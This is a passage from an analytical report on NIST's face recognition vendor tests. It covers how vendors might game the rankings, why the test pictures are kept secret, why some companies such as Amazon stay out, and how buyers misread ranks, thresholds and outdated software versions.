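| 1,000,000 | 0.004 points | 0.007 points |

These gains are upper estimates because they treat the nine results as independent. NIST tests every submission on the same pairs, so a developer benefits from luck only where its versions miss different pairs. If any two versions share half of their misses, the gain on 100,000 pairs falls from 0.021 to about 0.015 points. NIST also limits the gain by listing only a developer's two latest algorithms, since choosing the better of two adds only 0.008 points. But a developer that gets a lucky result can stop submitting and keep that result listed.

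An improvement of 0.02 percentage points means two fewer misses in every 10,000 genuine attempts, which is trivial for a buyer. It can matter much more for a developer's rank because the best algorithms are so close together. Clearview's 2024 algorithm, for example, ranked 66th in NIST's search test on frontal mugshots, although its miss rate was only 0.04 points above the best. If the miss rates of the 65 algorithms ahead of it were evenly spaced, a lucky gain of 0.01 points would move it up about 16 places.

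Picking the luckiest result is a mild problem because the gain grows very slowly with the number of attempts. The best of 30 is about 2 standard errors above the average, and the best of 1,000 only about 3.2. Combining results is a worse problem, identified in research on machine learning contests where people repeatedly submit answers to a hidden test. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a contestant who answers a set of yes-or-no questions at random many times, keeps the attempts that scored above half, and submits their majority vote. The vote beats chance on those questions, although the contestant knows nothing about the subject, because each score reveals a little about the hidden answers and the vote combines that information.

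That attack requires many attempts and a copy of the questions. NIST allows three attempts a year and never shows developers the pictures, so they can't choose an answer for a particular pair. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public rankings with final results on fresh data in more than 100 contests on the website Kaggle. It found little sign of substantial tuning to the public test, even though contestants had both advantages.

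No developer is known to have risen in NIST's tables mainly by tuning to the test. The most likely place to find such a case is 2018, when NIST ran its search test in rounds and gave developers technical feedback between them. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports that the Japanese company NEC cut its miss rate from 3.20% to 0.31% between June and October of that year. The test used 154,549 searches, so luck can't explain a drop of that size. Feedback alone doesn't explain it either, since Microsoft's miss rate rose slightly over the same months and that of the Chinese company Yitu stayed the same. NEC most likely had better software. A more direct check would be whether developers with many submissions lose more ground than others when NIST introduces new pictures, but no published analysis of this is known.

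### Training on pictures like the test's

Developers can collect pictures much like NIST's. In the FAQ, Grother and colleagues name MEDS as a public sample of mugshots, and IJB-A and perhaps Labeled Faces in the Wild as samples of press photographs.

Some developers can get much more than a sample. According to Knott and colleagues, only governments and large technology companies have large, accurately labeled collections. Developers usually don't see their customers' photographs, but Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) note in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* that customers of a cloud service upload their pictures to a computer that the developer may control. A company that runs such a service for a police force or border agency could build up a collection much like NIST's if its contract allows that, but a university laboratory could not. NIST has no rule against building such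 a collection, and developers don't disclose what they trained on.

Whether this counts as gaming depends on the buyer. A border agency benefits from software trained on border photographs. For a bank that checks selfies, the same training may raise the vendor's NIST score without helping the bank's customers.

NIST also tells the software what kind of picture it is processing. In 2020 each picture came with a label, such as "mugshot", or "wild" for less controlled photographs, including those from border crossings. Developers are allowed to process pictures differently depending on the label, so they could build a specialized model for each type. That is reasonable, because a police force knows its pictures are mugshots. But a customer whose pictures fit none of the labels may not get the accuracy in NIST's tables.

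Training on the test pictures themselves would be much worse. For visa, border and police photographs, a developer would need access to US government files, and no such case is known. The risk was greater for the 2.5 million photographs that NIST took from the internet for its search test. Grother and colleagues wrote in 2019 that this set was "not truly sequestered", although developers did not know which photographs it contained. A developer with a large enough collection from the web could have trained on some of them without knowing it. By 2021 the search test used six sets of pictures, all sequestered, and no longer included the internet photographs.

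### Submitting a prototype

NIST accepts prototypes, and companies routinely and openly submit them. Paravision's 2025 announcement described an "upcoming" product. Two years earlier, it had advertised NIST results for the previous generation, which it planned to deliver to partners that summer, according to Biometric Update's *Newer algorithms join incumbent facial recognition developers among accuracy leaders*. Grother and colleagues describe the algorithms in the search test in general as prototypes from the research laboratories of mostly commercial suppliers.

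In such cases the gap between test and product may last only a few months, but nothing obliges a company to sell what it tested. It could send NIST a slow, accurate version and sell a faster one, which can be much less accurate. Of two NEC algorithms from 2018, one prepared templates much faster than the other but missed twenty times as many people. Because developers can submit a different program from the one they sell, they don't need to write software that detects when it is being tested.

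NIST guards against gaming by setting time limits and by publishing speed, memory use and template size next to the error rates. In 2017 it accepted software that needed graphics processors, which are faster and more expensive than ordinary ones, but it had stopped by early 2019. These measures keep out prototypes that would be impractical to run, but a company can still submit a practical prototype that it never intends to release.

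Still, accepting prototypes lets universities take part and shows buyers what will soon be available. Grother and colleagues advise users of face recognition to check whether their installed software is older than the tested prototypes and to ask their suppliers for the latest version.

### Software that contacts a server or remembers pictures

If software under test could reach the internet, it could send NIST's secret photographs to the developer for training. It could also send difficult pairs of photographs to a larger model, or to a person, and return the answer as its own.

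NIST runs the tests without network access and forbids the software to use anything except main memory unless the test's instructions allow it. If the software tries to contact a server or open any other outside resource, NIST will stop all of the submitting organization's tests and delete all of its test reports, and it may make the violation public. For a company that has advertised its NIST results for years, this would do far more harm than a bad score.

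NIST's ban on adapting to the test pictures also covers another trick. Software that saved every face it processed could use a clear picture of someone to recognize a blurred one later in the test. In the 2017 rules, NIST said it would check for this but did not describe how. One simple check would be to submit the same pair of pictures at different times and see whether the score changes. Grother and Ngan wrote that NIST could respond to a violation by ending the evaluation of all the supplier's software and recording the violation in its published reports.

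No violation of either rule is publicly known. NIST does not promise to announce every violation, so it could have handled one privately, but competitors would probably notice if all of a company's results disappeared.

### One algorithm under several names

A developer could get around the four-month limit by entering nearly the same algorithm under several company names. This would give the developer more attempts and more rows in the table, and could push competitors down the ranking.

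Gaming has been a concern in other contests. *Reminder concerning evaluation rules*, a notice from the organizers of an academic machine learning challenge, said that some teams might have gained an advantage by registering several email addresses. The organizers made every team register a single address and, to make up for the advantage, raised the number of attempts on the hidden test to 20.

NIST's rules make this harder. They bar anonymous entries, require a company email address and a real web presence, and let NIST reject a name that doesn't represent the organization submitting the software. The name must also be that of the software's main provider. A company with several subsidiaries could still meet these conditions. NIST receives only compiled code, so it can't compare the source code of two entries to see whether they are the same.

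It could compare their scores, however, since two copies of one algorithm would give every pair the same score. The participation agreement and the FAQ do not mention such a check. Outsiders can look for hints in the published tables. In March 2020, two versions of an algorithm from Micro Focus failed to produce a template for the same share of pictures, to four decimal places, in each of four sets. They probably used the same software to find faces, which is normal for two versions from one developer, but the same pattern under two company names would be suspicious. No such case at NIST is known.

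### Aiming at the main ranking

NIST publishes error rates for several kinds of pictures, but it has to list the developers in some order. If the error rate on one kind of picture decides that order, a developer has a reason to work on that kind and neglect the others.

In July 2019 NIST sorted developers by their average rank on mugshots, visa photographs and internet photographs, to reward accuracy across all three. It soon added a fourth category, comparing visa photographs with border pictures. Biometric Update's *Yitu and VisionLabs impress in latest NIST facial recognition test results* reported in September 2019 that VisionLabs was first on mugshots and on matching visa photographs to border pictures, Yitu on visa photographs and Hikvision on internet photographs.

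NIST later dropped the average and sorted the table only by results for matching visa photos against border photos. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, a 2025 talk at a NIST conference, Klare, from the face recognition company ROC, complained that most people take this order as the official ranking. He pointed to a company that the table listed fifth, though it had the second-lowest average error rate across all the columns.

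There is no known case of a developer improving only on the pictures that decide the ranking, and Klare's own figures suggest it isn't common. He compared the ten best algorithms from the previous three years with the ten best older ones. The newer algorithms had error rates about 1.5 times lower when matching visa pictures to border pictures and about 1.3 times lower when matching border pictures to kiosk pictures, while mugshot results had hardly changed. The largest improvement, more than threefold, was on pictures of heads turned by over 45 degrees, which don't decide the ranking. This isn't conclusive, because those pictures come from the same kind of comparison as the main column, and work on one may help with the other.

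Klare suggested sorting by the average error rate across all the columns, but that would give the hardest pictures most of the weight. The six error rates for Neurotechnology's algorithm in October 2026 add up to 5.73 points, and kiosk pictures account for 3.78 of them. Averaging ranks, as NIST did in 2019, avoids this problem, but then a developer's position also depends on which other companies have entered, and a tiny difference in error rate can count as much as a large one. Any single ranking will favor some pictures over others, and companies can still advertise whichever column suits them.

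### What happened to public face tests

Before companies paid much attention to NIST's continuous test, many quoted their scores on public collections of photographs. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which the University of Massachusetts released in 2007, has about 13,000 pictures, mostly from news stories. Its standard test uses 6,000 pairs, half of them non-mated. By the rule of three, 3,000 non-mated pairs can't support a claim of a false match rate below 1 in 1,000. Even the loosest setting in NIST's current table is a hundred times stricter than that. Grother and colleagues called the LFW test an easy task.

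MegaFace, the University of Washington's public collection, was a harder test because the software had to find a person among up to a million others. But its main measure was how often the software ranked the right person first, with no threshold for declaring a match, so like Clearview's panel, it provided little information about false alarms.

Anyone could download LFW and MegaFace, so developers could train on the test pictures, deliberately or by accident. Both contain many celebrities, whose photographs are also common in the web collections that developers use for training. Knott and colleagues write that using public datasets often lets test data leak into training. It is unclear how much leakage raised scores on either collection. Some of the progress was real, since error rates on NIST's hidden photographs fell sharply in the same years. But a reader can't tell how much of a 99%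 score on a public set is due to leakage.

### The price of secrecy

Keeping the pictures secret prevents this kind of leak. It also protects the visa applicants, travelers and arrested people in them, who never agreed to appear in a public dataset.

The drawback, as Knott and colleagues point out, is that outsiders can't check the pictures, so people accept the figures because of NIST's reputation rather than peer review.

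This matters because the data have had flaws. When Grother and colleagues looked through the remaining misses in the 2018 search test, some of the supposedly frontal photographs turned out to be side views, pictures of objects or pictures filed under the wrong person. Removing them changed the miss rates substantially. These are the figures for a search of 12 million people, each with one recent photograph:

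| Algorithm and measure | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| NEC-2, right person not ranked first | 0.31% | 0.13% |
| Microsoft-5, right person not ranked first | 0.52% | 0.37% |
| NEC-2, right person not in the top 50 | 0.25% | 0.08% |
| Microsoft-5, right person not in the top 50 | 0.21% | 0.09% |

Bad data usually affect all algorithms alike, but here correcting them moved the lead on the top-50 measure from Microsoft to NEC, which was then very slightly ahead. Microsoft had probably led because its software was good at matching side views to frontal photographs, so it found people in pictures that did not belong in the test.

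In 2020 NIST removed more pictures, including tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on walls. This reversed the 2019 report's finding that storing several photographs of each person could halve the miss rate. After the cleanup, searches were more accurate against a single recent photograph than against several.

NIST found these errors itself and published the corrections, which is a good reason to trust it. But nobody outside could have found them, because a company can't check whether NIST has labeled a photograph correctly. Timing errors are easier for companies to detect because they can time their own software. In early 2020, NIST discovered that a software bug had made some algorithms look slower than they were. Biometric Update's *Trueface jumps into top ten in genuine face biometric template matching time* reports that the company Trueface noticed its published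 speed had improved although it had not submitted anything new.

Klare would like NIST to study the remaining errors and share what it finds with developers. He asks whether the best algorithms all fail on the same mugshots, and if so, whether the algorithms or the labels are wrong. He also suggests testing at stricter false match rates, such as one in 10 million, where the best algorithms may still differ. Developers who received the difficult pictures could tune their algorithms to them, but NIST can avoid most of that risk by describing the types of error without releasing the pictures, as it did in 2019.

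As an alternative, Knott and colleagues offer a test on recent web photographs, which anyone can repeat. But each new test needs new photographs, because a set is fresh only the first time it is used. Web pictures of athletes and celebrities also can't replace visa or border photographs.

Another proposal is to test systems where people will use them. A white paper from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2020) gives guidance on measuring the accuracy of face recognition in new settings. It drew on a workshop whose participants largely agreed that performance in such settings was very uncertain. A police force or bank that runs its own tests knows its pictures and can check the labels, so it doesn't have to rely on NIST for that part. But it would learn little about how its supplier compares with others unless it tested several suppliers' systems.

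None of these proposals would let outsiders check the pictures NIST used to produce its tables. NIST could allow a few independent statisticians to examine them under a confidentiality agreement. Developers would still not see the pictures, and readers would no longer have to trust NIST alone for the results.

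## Why do developers submit to NIST, and why do some stay away?

NIST can test only the software that developers choose to send. In June 2019 Charles Romine, who directed the NIST laboratory responsible for the face tests, told Congress that the program was voluntary and that NIST had no regulatory authority to make developers fix what it found (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, *Facial Recognition Technology*, 2019). Hundreds of developers have entered anyway, but Amazon, one of the best-known sellers of face recognition, stayed out.

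### What a developer gains

Submitting to NIST costs developers little. NIST charges nothing for the face tests or, according to its *MINEX III FAQs*, for its fingerprint test. Developers pay for their own work, and under the face search agreement they cannot claim any of that cost back from the government. In the FAQ for the face tests, Grother and colleagues write that NIST runs software only on Linux, and that developers should be able to separate the matching code from the rest of a product. A company whose matcher already runs on Linux servers probably needs little extra work to submit.

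A company that submits to NIST gets a comparison with its rivals that it could not make itself, because competitors rarely hand over their software. In Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), a research director at the French company Idemia called NIST's work the only independent testing of these commercial products and doubted that face recognition would have come so far without it. Idemia advertises its NIST results, so it has an interest in praising the test, but in 2018 there were few alternatives.

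A good result can also lead directly to a sale. At the 2019 hearing Kimberly Del Greco, an FBI official, said that the bureau had used NIST's test to choose a new algorithm for searching its mugshots. The new algorithm ranked the right person first in 99.12% of searches and in the top 50 in 99.72%. Other buyers require a NIST test, so a vendor that stays out can't compete for their contracts. In *AWS Rekognition NIST*, a thread on Amazon's support forum, a customer asked whether Amazon planned to have its software tested, because many contracts at the customer's company required it.

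NIST also lets developers use their results in advertising, but they must state that the results are not an endorsement by NIST and give the address of the program's website. Many developers do so. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced "top performance" in the search test in August, and ROC (2025) presented itself as the leading American vendor.

Unknown companies probably gain the most from submitting, because a high ranking brings publicity they could hardly buy. Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition evaluations showcase accuracy gains, new developers* reported in July 2024 that Viante.AI, a relative newcomer from Dubai, had placed in the top five in several verification categories with an algorithm it had submitted the month before.

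### What a developer risks

The main risk of submitting is that the developer has to commit before it knows the result. Once NIST has received the software, the developer can no longer withdraw unnoticed. NIST tells the developer its results but does not ask for permission to publish them. At the testing laboratory iBeta, by contrast, the vendor sees the result before deciding whether to make it public.

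NIST follows the same policy in other tests. In its fingerprint test, NIST may announce a company's participation as soon as the software arrives. It does not remove poor results, but suggests that the company send a better algorithm after 90 days. NIST's *Agreement to Participate in Friction Ridge Image and Features Technology Evaluation* (2025), which covers searches of fingerprint databases, also bars anonymous entry.

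A poor face recognition result becomes less visible because NIST's main tables favor a developer's two latest algorithms, so two better submissions can displace a bad one after about eight months. But NIST keeps the old reports online, where anyone can cite them. When the Federal Trade Commission challenged IntelliVision's advertising in 2024, it relied partly on NIST's results for algorithms that the company had submitted as early as 2019. If IntelliVision had never entered, the commission would have had less evidence against the company.

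Submitting is riskier for a well-known company than for a startup. A startup that ranks 60th has little reputation to lose because few people have heard of it. A well-known company with the same rank may see it reported in headlines and used in competitors' sales pitches. The company also has less to gain from a good rank, because it already has customers who trust its name.

### Amazon's absence

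In January 2019, Amazon gave its reasons for staying away in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, an AWS blog post that disputed the MIT audit. The first version objected that NIST tested a single model in isolation, Biometric Update reported. Amazon rewrote that passage on February 1, saying it wanted to reflect the current state of testing with NIST accurately. The new version says that Rekognition "can't be 'downloaded' for testing outside of AWS" and that testing its components separately can't reproduce what customers experience. It repeats Amazon's offer to work with NIST, now on a test that would use the service's programming interface.

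NIST responded in December, when it published its study of demographic differences, in which Amazon had not taken part. Grother told the *Washington Post* that other companies with cloud services had managed to submit their algorithms. He said Microsoft, for example, had sent "very capable and very reliable software", and said of Amazon, "Our test remains open if they elect to participate" (Harwell (2019), in *Federal study confirms racial bias of many facial-recognition systems*).

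Lauren Chambers criticized Amazon on Privacy SOS, a website of the ACLU of Massachusetts. She wrote that 99 other developers had packaged their algorithms for NIST, and concluded that Amazon cared more about protecting its reputation than about independent verification.

Amazon's technical point is partly right. NIST bars software from contacting a server, so it can't test Rekognition in the form that customers use. Changing that rule would mean sending visa photographs and mugshots to Amazon's computers, where they would no longer be secret. It would probably raise legal problems too, since NIST cites the Privacy Act as its reason for not sharing fingerprint images, and photographs of travelers and arrested people are no less sensitive.

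Amazon could still have sent NIST its matching algorithm alone, and buyers would have learned how it compares with others on the same pictures. The score would not have described the whole service, but that is true of most entries, because NIST tests algorithms without cameras and accepts prototypes.

Amazon has let outsiders test its cloud software on terms other than NIST's. iBeta's *Amazon Rekognition PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2023) reports that the laboratory spent two weeks trying to fool Rekognition's liveness check through a phone app connected to Amazon's servers. Liveness is a different task from matching, and iBeta makes its own fakes, so it had no secret government images to protect. Amazon could also have kept a failure private.

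The critics' reading is harder to support. Chambers cited earlier research on bias in Rekognition, but the best-known study, the MIT audit, had not tested face matching. Rekognition was also one of the two most accurate services in the test that Knott and colleagues published in 2025, so Amazon was probably not still hiding a bad matcher by then. The result is weaker evidence about 2019, when the software was several versions older. Amazon may have judged that a middling rank would hurt it more than a good one would help.

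Little seems to have changed since, and no Amazon entry in NIST's matching tests is publicly known as of late 2026. The pressure on Amazon eased in June 2020, when it banned police from using Rekognition, the use that had worried critics most. The ban was for one year, but Amazon later extended it indefinitely. The only reply to the customer who asked about a NIST test pointed out that Rekognition has FedRAMP authorization, which is based on a NIST publication. FedRAMP is the US government's program for checking the security of cloud services, and it doesn't test how accurately they match faces.

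### Microsoft and the foreign entrants

Microsoft is the most useful comparison because it also sold face recognition as a cloud service. It entered the 2018 search test and was among the leaders, so a company of similar size and skill to Amazon could overcome the obstacle Amazon described. The work might still have been harder for Amazon, since the two services may differ internally.

Chinese developers such as Yitu and Russian ones such as VisionLabs also entered, and some led categories in 2019. A company can take part without selling anything in the United States, and a high rank in an American government test impresses buyers in other countries too.

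Chinese participation became awkward in October 2019, when the US Commerce Department put Yitu, Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese companies on its Entity List over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. American firms need a license to export to companies on the list. In its fingerprint FAQ, NIST tells developers to check the list to see whether they may participate. The face search agreement of January 2021 contains no such instruction, and a month later Grother and colleagues listed SenseTime among the developers with newly added results. Chinese algorithms still appeared in Grother's slides in 2026.

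Whether NIST should test such companies is open to dispute. A company under US sanctions gets a free test on pictures that nobody else can offer, and a result it can show to customers. The required sentence about endorsement barely reduces the prestige. But US agencies and companies learn how good foreign software is, including software they would never buy. When Clearview ranked first among US companies in 2021, SenseTime was ahead of it in NIST's table. The benefit to the foreign company is limited, because it receives error rates and never sees the pictures. If NIST excluded these companies, the table would make the American ones look more competitive than they are.

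Some American vendors already prefer a narrower comparison. Rank One Computing, now called ROC, once described its algorithm as the only "Western-friendly" submission in a recent NIST test, according to Biometric Update. A buyer who can't use Chinese or Russian software may find a ranking without those developers more useful than the full one, as long as the vendor says which developers it left out.

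### What silence should tell a buyer

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out why buyers should be suspicious of a seller who says nothing about quality. They assumed that sellers know how good their products are, can prove it at no cost, and can stay silent but can't lie.

Suppose three companies sell face matching for the same kind of kiosk. Alder's software rejects 1% of genuine users, Birch's 5% and Cedar's 6%. Buyers know the three rates but not which company has which.

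If nobody publishes, buyers expect the average, 4%, from each company. Alder is better than that, so it publishes. Buyers now know that the other two have rates of 5% and 6%, so they expect 5.5% from each. Birch, at 5%, is better than that, so it publishes too. Buyers can then work out that Cedar's rate is 6%, so Cedar gains nothing by staying silent. With more companies, the process takes more steps, and at each step the best company that hasn't published has a reason to publish.

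The argument depends on buyers noticing who is missing. Suppose that a share s of buyers don't notice, and assume that any company without a published result is average, at 4%. The rest reason as before and expect 5.5% from Birch if it stays silent. Averaged over all buyers, the rate they expect from a silent Birch is

4s + 5.5(1 − s) = 5.5 − 1.5s.

This is below Birch's true 5% whenever more than a third of buyers are inattentive (s > 1/3). Birch then does better by keeping quiet, and only Alder publishes. Cedar gains from silence if even a few buyers are inattentive.

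Buyers can easily overlook companies that stay away, because NIST's table lists only those that submitted. To find the missing ones, a buyer would have to check the table against a list of every company that sells face recognition. Journalists and campaigners noticed that Amazon was missing because it was famous. ID4Africa, an organization that promotes digital identity in Africa, publicly urged Facebook to settle questions about bias by entering NIST's test, according to a headline in Biometric Update. A small vendor of door locks is unlikely to get the same attention. If a contract requires a NIST result, the buyer doesn't have to look for missing companies.

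The other assumptions can fail as well. Entering takes some work, and Birch, which improves its standing by only half a point, may not bother. A company may not know how its software will do on NIST's pictures, which makes entering risky. It may also have an innocent reason for staying out, as Amazon says it does, and buyers can't easily tell a good reason from an excuse. Or it may publish its own tests, as Amazon did, and a buyer who accepts those as a substitute for NIST's will not treat the company as silent.

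Amazon's case therefore supports only a weak inference. Its absence was a reason to ask for better evidence, and the evidence Knott and colleagues later gathered was fairly good. The absence of hundreds of lesser-known vendors may matter more, because no outsider has tested them. If the weakest companies tend to stay away, NIST's median, which covers only the companies that entered, makes the software on the market look better than it is.

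### Other rules for taking part

Other tests and laws handle names and publicity differently.

| Arrangement | Who decides on participation | Who sees a poor result | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's face tests | The developer | Everyone, with the developer's name | Yes, with a disclaimer |
| NIST's sequestered speaker test | The developer | Everyone, with the developer's name, if NIST publishes | No use of NIST's name in advertisements |
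| Homeland Security's Rally | The vendor | Everyone, under an alias | Yes, if the vendor reveals its alias |
| Washington State's law | The public agency that deploys the system | The vendor, and others if the tester publishes | No rule |

In the Remote Identity Validation Rally, a vendor sees its results before deciding whether to reveal its alias, which removes most of the risk of entering. The rally also gives buyers an accurate picture of the whole field, including the failures, which iBeta's letters never do. But the vendors that identify themselves are mostly the winners, so buyers can't tell which three products rejected more than half of genuine users on some phones.

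A buyer who knows that a vendor took part can still learn something from its silence. Sixteen systems entered the selfie-matching track, so before any vendor came forward, each system had a 3 in 16 chance (19%) of being one of those three. If the vendors of the five systems that met every goal have all come forward and no others have, the chance for each remaining system rises to 3 in 11 (27%). A buyer can get a better answer by requiring vendors to disclose their aliases as a condition of bidding, and a refusal would strongly suggest a poor result.

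NIST's tests of speaker recognition, software that identifies people by voice, limit publicity instead. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Speaker Recognition Sequestered Evaluation* (2024) bars anonymous entry, as the face test does. But NIST says only that it "may" publish the results, and developers receive "some" of their own at the discretion of the test's sponsor. Participants may use their results for their own purposes with the usual disclaimer, but they may not put NIST's name on any advertisement, product or service related to the agreement. These rules are hard to reconcile because the disclaimer itself contains NIST's name. The safest reading is that a company may report its score in a technical paper but not in a sales brochure.

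The rules for NIST's older and larger series of speaker evaluations have gone further, barring participants from advertising their rank and from publicly comparing their results with a competitor's without that competitor's consent. This prevents the selective boasting that is common in face recognition. But the ban also removes one of the main commercial reasons to enter, so it suits a research community better than a market where NIST wants every vendor to take part.

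In Washington State, vendors must allow outside testing of face recognition that state and local agencies deploy. A 2020 law, in force since July 2021, tells these agencies to require their supplier to provide an interface through which outsiders can run legitimate, independent and reasonable tests. The tests are meant to cover accuracy and unfair differences between groups, such as those defined by race, sex, age or disability. If a test finds a material unfair difference, the supplier has 90 days to produce and carry out a plan to reduce it. Microsoft, whose software NIST had already tested, publicly supported the law.

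This answers Amazon's objection, because testers would use the service as customers do and nobody would have to download anything. The law adds little for a service like Rekognition, which Knott and colleagues could test by buying an ordinary subscription. The law matters more for a company like Clearview, which does not sell its search engine to the general public. But the duty applies only when a Washington agency deploys the product, and the law does not appoint a tester, pay for one or require anyone to publish the results. No published test is known to have relied on it.

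The law also makes a good test set hard to reuse. To help the supplier fix a problem, the tester must disclose the data and method in enough detail for the supplier to repeat the whole test. The supplier could then train on those pictures, so the next test would need new ones. NIST avoids this by keeping its pictures secret, so it could not use them for a test of this kind.

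## How do buyers read the results, and what do they get wrong?

NIST publishes far more detail than a police chief or a bank's security manager is likely to read. These buyers are more likely to see its results in a vendor's press release, or in a contract or law that requires a NIST score. Press releases report good results, usually as a rank.

### First place in what?

ROC, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) and Paravision all sell to governments and advertise top results in NIST's tests. Paravision does so on a page called *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind*.

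| Company | Claim | Task | Gallery | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC, September 2025 | First in investigative search | Kiosk and immigration-lane pictures against visa photographs, no threshold | 1.6 million people | Western vendors |
| ROC, September 2025 | First, and third worldwide | Verification with visa and border pictures | None | Western vendors, then everyone |
| Idemia, August 2026 | First in every mugshot search | Search, probably with a threshold | Up to 12 million people | Everyone |
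| Paravision, citing June 2023 | Lowest worst-case false match rate | Verification, by demographic group | None | Everyone |

ROC's first places depend on excluding vendors it doesn't consider Western, a term it does not define. Its lead in search is also in what NIST (2021) calls "investigation", where the threshold is zero and false alarms don't count. In "identification", where the threshold is higher, ROC claims second place among Western vendors.

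Idemia's claim is broader, but the company gives no miss rates. It says its errors in matching border pictures to visa photographs fell by more than 40% from its 2025 submission. If the old miss rate was 0.20%, a 40% drop would bring it to 0.12%, or eight fewer misses per 10,000 searches. Idemia's lead may also be small. That same month, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the gaps between vendors were narrowing, and by mid-September the newcomer TrueSight had risen high in the rankings of the same test.

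Paravision's claim is the easiest to check because it includes an error rate. The company reports a false non-match rate (FNMR) below 0.65% for every demographic group, at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 100,000. But the result dates from June 2023, and Paravision has submitted newer algorithms, so a buyer should ask for the figures for the version on offer.

Companies can also advertise how much their ranking has improved. Entrust's algorithm rose from 289th to 178th in NIST's main verification column, which Biometric Update described as a leap of more than 100 places. That is progress, but 177 algorithms still ranked higher.

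### "NIST certified"

NIST does not certify face recognition algorithms, and the last-ranked algorithm has been through the same evaluation as the first. Since October 2026, NIST has required newcomers to its search test to meet a minimum accuracy in verification. This is the closest thing to a pass mark, but it only decides who may enter the test.

The 2021 version of the NIST agreement for the search test requires companies that use their results to add a sentence saying that NIST does not endorse any company or product. Neither ROC's announcement nor Idemia's includes that sentence in its text. Idemia's standard company description instead suggests endorsement, calling the company "recognized by" NIST as a top-ranking participant. NIST also accepts no obligation to favor participants in future contracts.

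Journalists also confuse NIST evaluation with certification. Biometric Update's *Studies show US police facial recognition use is advancing* described a Virginia law as requiring NIST to certify an algorithm's score, but the law only requires NIST to have evaluated the algorithm. Testing laboratories add to the confusion because a lab like iBeta can truthfully advertise its own NIST accreditation, which does not cover the products it tests.

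### Rank against threshold

Suppose a border agency compares two algorithms at a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.3%. In 20,000 searches for people who are in the gallery, Algorithm A misses 20 (0.10%) and Algorithm B misses 30 (0.15%). That difference could separate the top of NIST's table from about 50th place, as a similar gap did for Clearview's 2024 algorithm.

Suppose the agency also runs 100,000 searches for people who aren't in the gallery. At an FPIR of 0.3%, it gets 300 false alerts. Lowering the threshold until the FPIR reaches 3% raises that to 3,000. At ten minutes per alert, the extra 2,700 take 450 hours of staff time. The agency also misses fewer people at the lower threshold. Its choice of threshold affects its daily work far more than its choice between A and B.

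Buyers can also mistake a low miss rate for a high chance that an alert is correct. Suppose the searches cover the 100,000 people who aren't in the gallery and only 1,000 who are. With the stricter threshold, Algorithm A produces 999 correct alerts and 300 false ones, so 77% of its alerts are correct. With the looser threshold, A still finds at least 99.9% of the 1,000 people, but only about 25% of its alerts are correct.

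A third mistake is treating an error rate per comparison as a rate per search. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, list a false positive rate of 0.0001% for face recognition and 0.1% for fingerprint examiners. They warn that the figures come from good pictures and from studies that other researchers have criticized. A rate of 0.0001% is one in a million, and Florida's police face database held over 38.5 million images in 2022. At that rate, a single search of the whole database would return about 38 false matches.

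### The installed version

NIST's table may not include the software a buyer is using. In 2025 British police were searching their national database with version 5.5 of a product from the German company Cognitec. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reported that Cognitec had released that version in 2020 and was by then selling version 5.9. Cognitec's latest entry at NIST, cognitec_007, belonged to a different series of algorithms, so its figure in the table was for software the police did not have. A Cognitec manager put its accuracy somewhere between that of versions 5.5 and 5.9.

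Accuracy depends heavily on the age of the software. Between Cognitec's 2018 and 2024 submissions to NIST, the false match rate for the group with the highest rate, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% to 0.5%. Police in New South Wales, Australia, licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011 and used it until 2025 without ever updating it.

The Virginia State Police (2025) show how a buyer can report this properly. Their annual report names the reseller, the software version (Rank One 2.4.4) and the algorithm (RankOne-015), and links to NIST's results for that algorithm. The force stopped using the system in March 2024.

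### Worse pictures

Police often search with frames from security cameras, but NIST's main tables don't report results for images quite like these. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) cites forensic guidance that face recognition typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes. NIST's border photos average 38 pixels, and a distant camera may capture fewer.

Cuellar and colleagues measured how errors change as image quality falls. They generated 50,000 artificial faces, drew a gallery of 167 and searched it with altered versions of faces, about half of which were in the gallery. They varied contrast, brightness, blur, head angle and resolution, and repeated the experiment 256 times with an open-source matcher. Misses rose as quality fell, especially with blur and low resolution. False positives were most common near the original quality, though low contrast and high brightness could also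 produce many. Error rates were higher for women and Black people, and highest for Black women.

The pattern of misses is believable because blurring destroys details a matcher needs. The low false positive rates are weaker evidence about police work, since a gallery of 167 gives strangers few chances to match. NIST's Patrick Grother found that tiny pictures can produce high scores between different people, so a police force shouldn't assume that bad pictures are harmless.

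The survey *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) includes a test on real surveillance pictures. With a gallery of 202 people, the software ranked the right person first in 62.0% of searches. Adding 10,000 strangers to the gallery lowered the figure to 48.4%. In NIST's test, the best algorithms rank the right person first in more than 99.9% of frontal mugshot searches against a gallery of 1.6 million.

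### The person who checks the match

Police forces usually respond to such figures by saying that a person checks every match. NIST's main tests don't cover that step, and it can fail too. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on behalf of Robert Dillon, a Florida crabber, describes one such failure. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. Police searched with a grainy surveillance image, and Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, appeared among the candidates. They arrested him, and the charges were later dropped.

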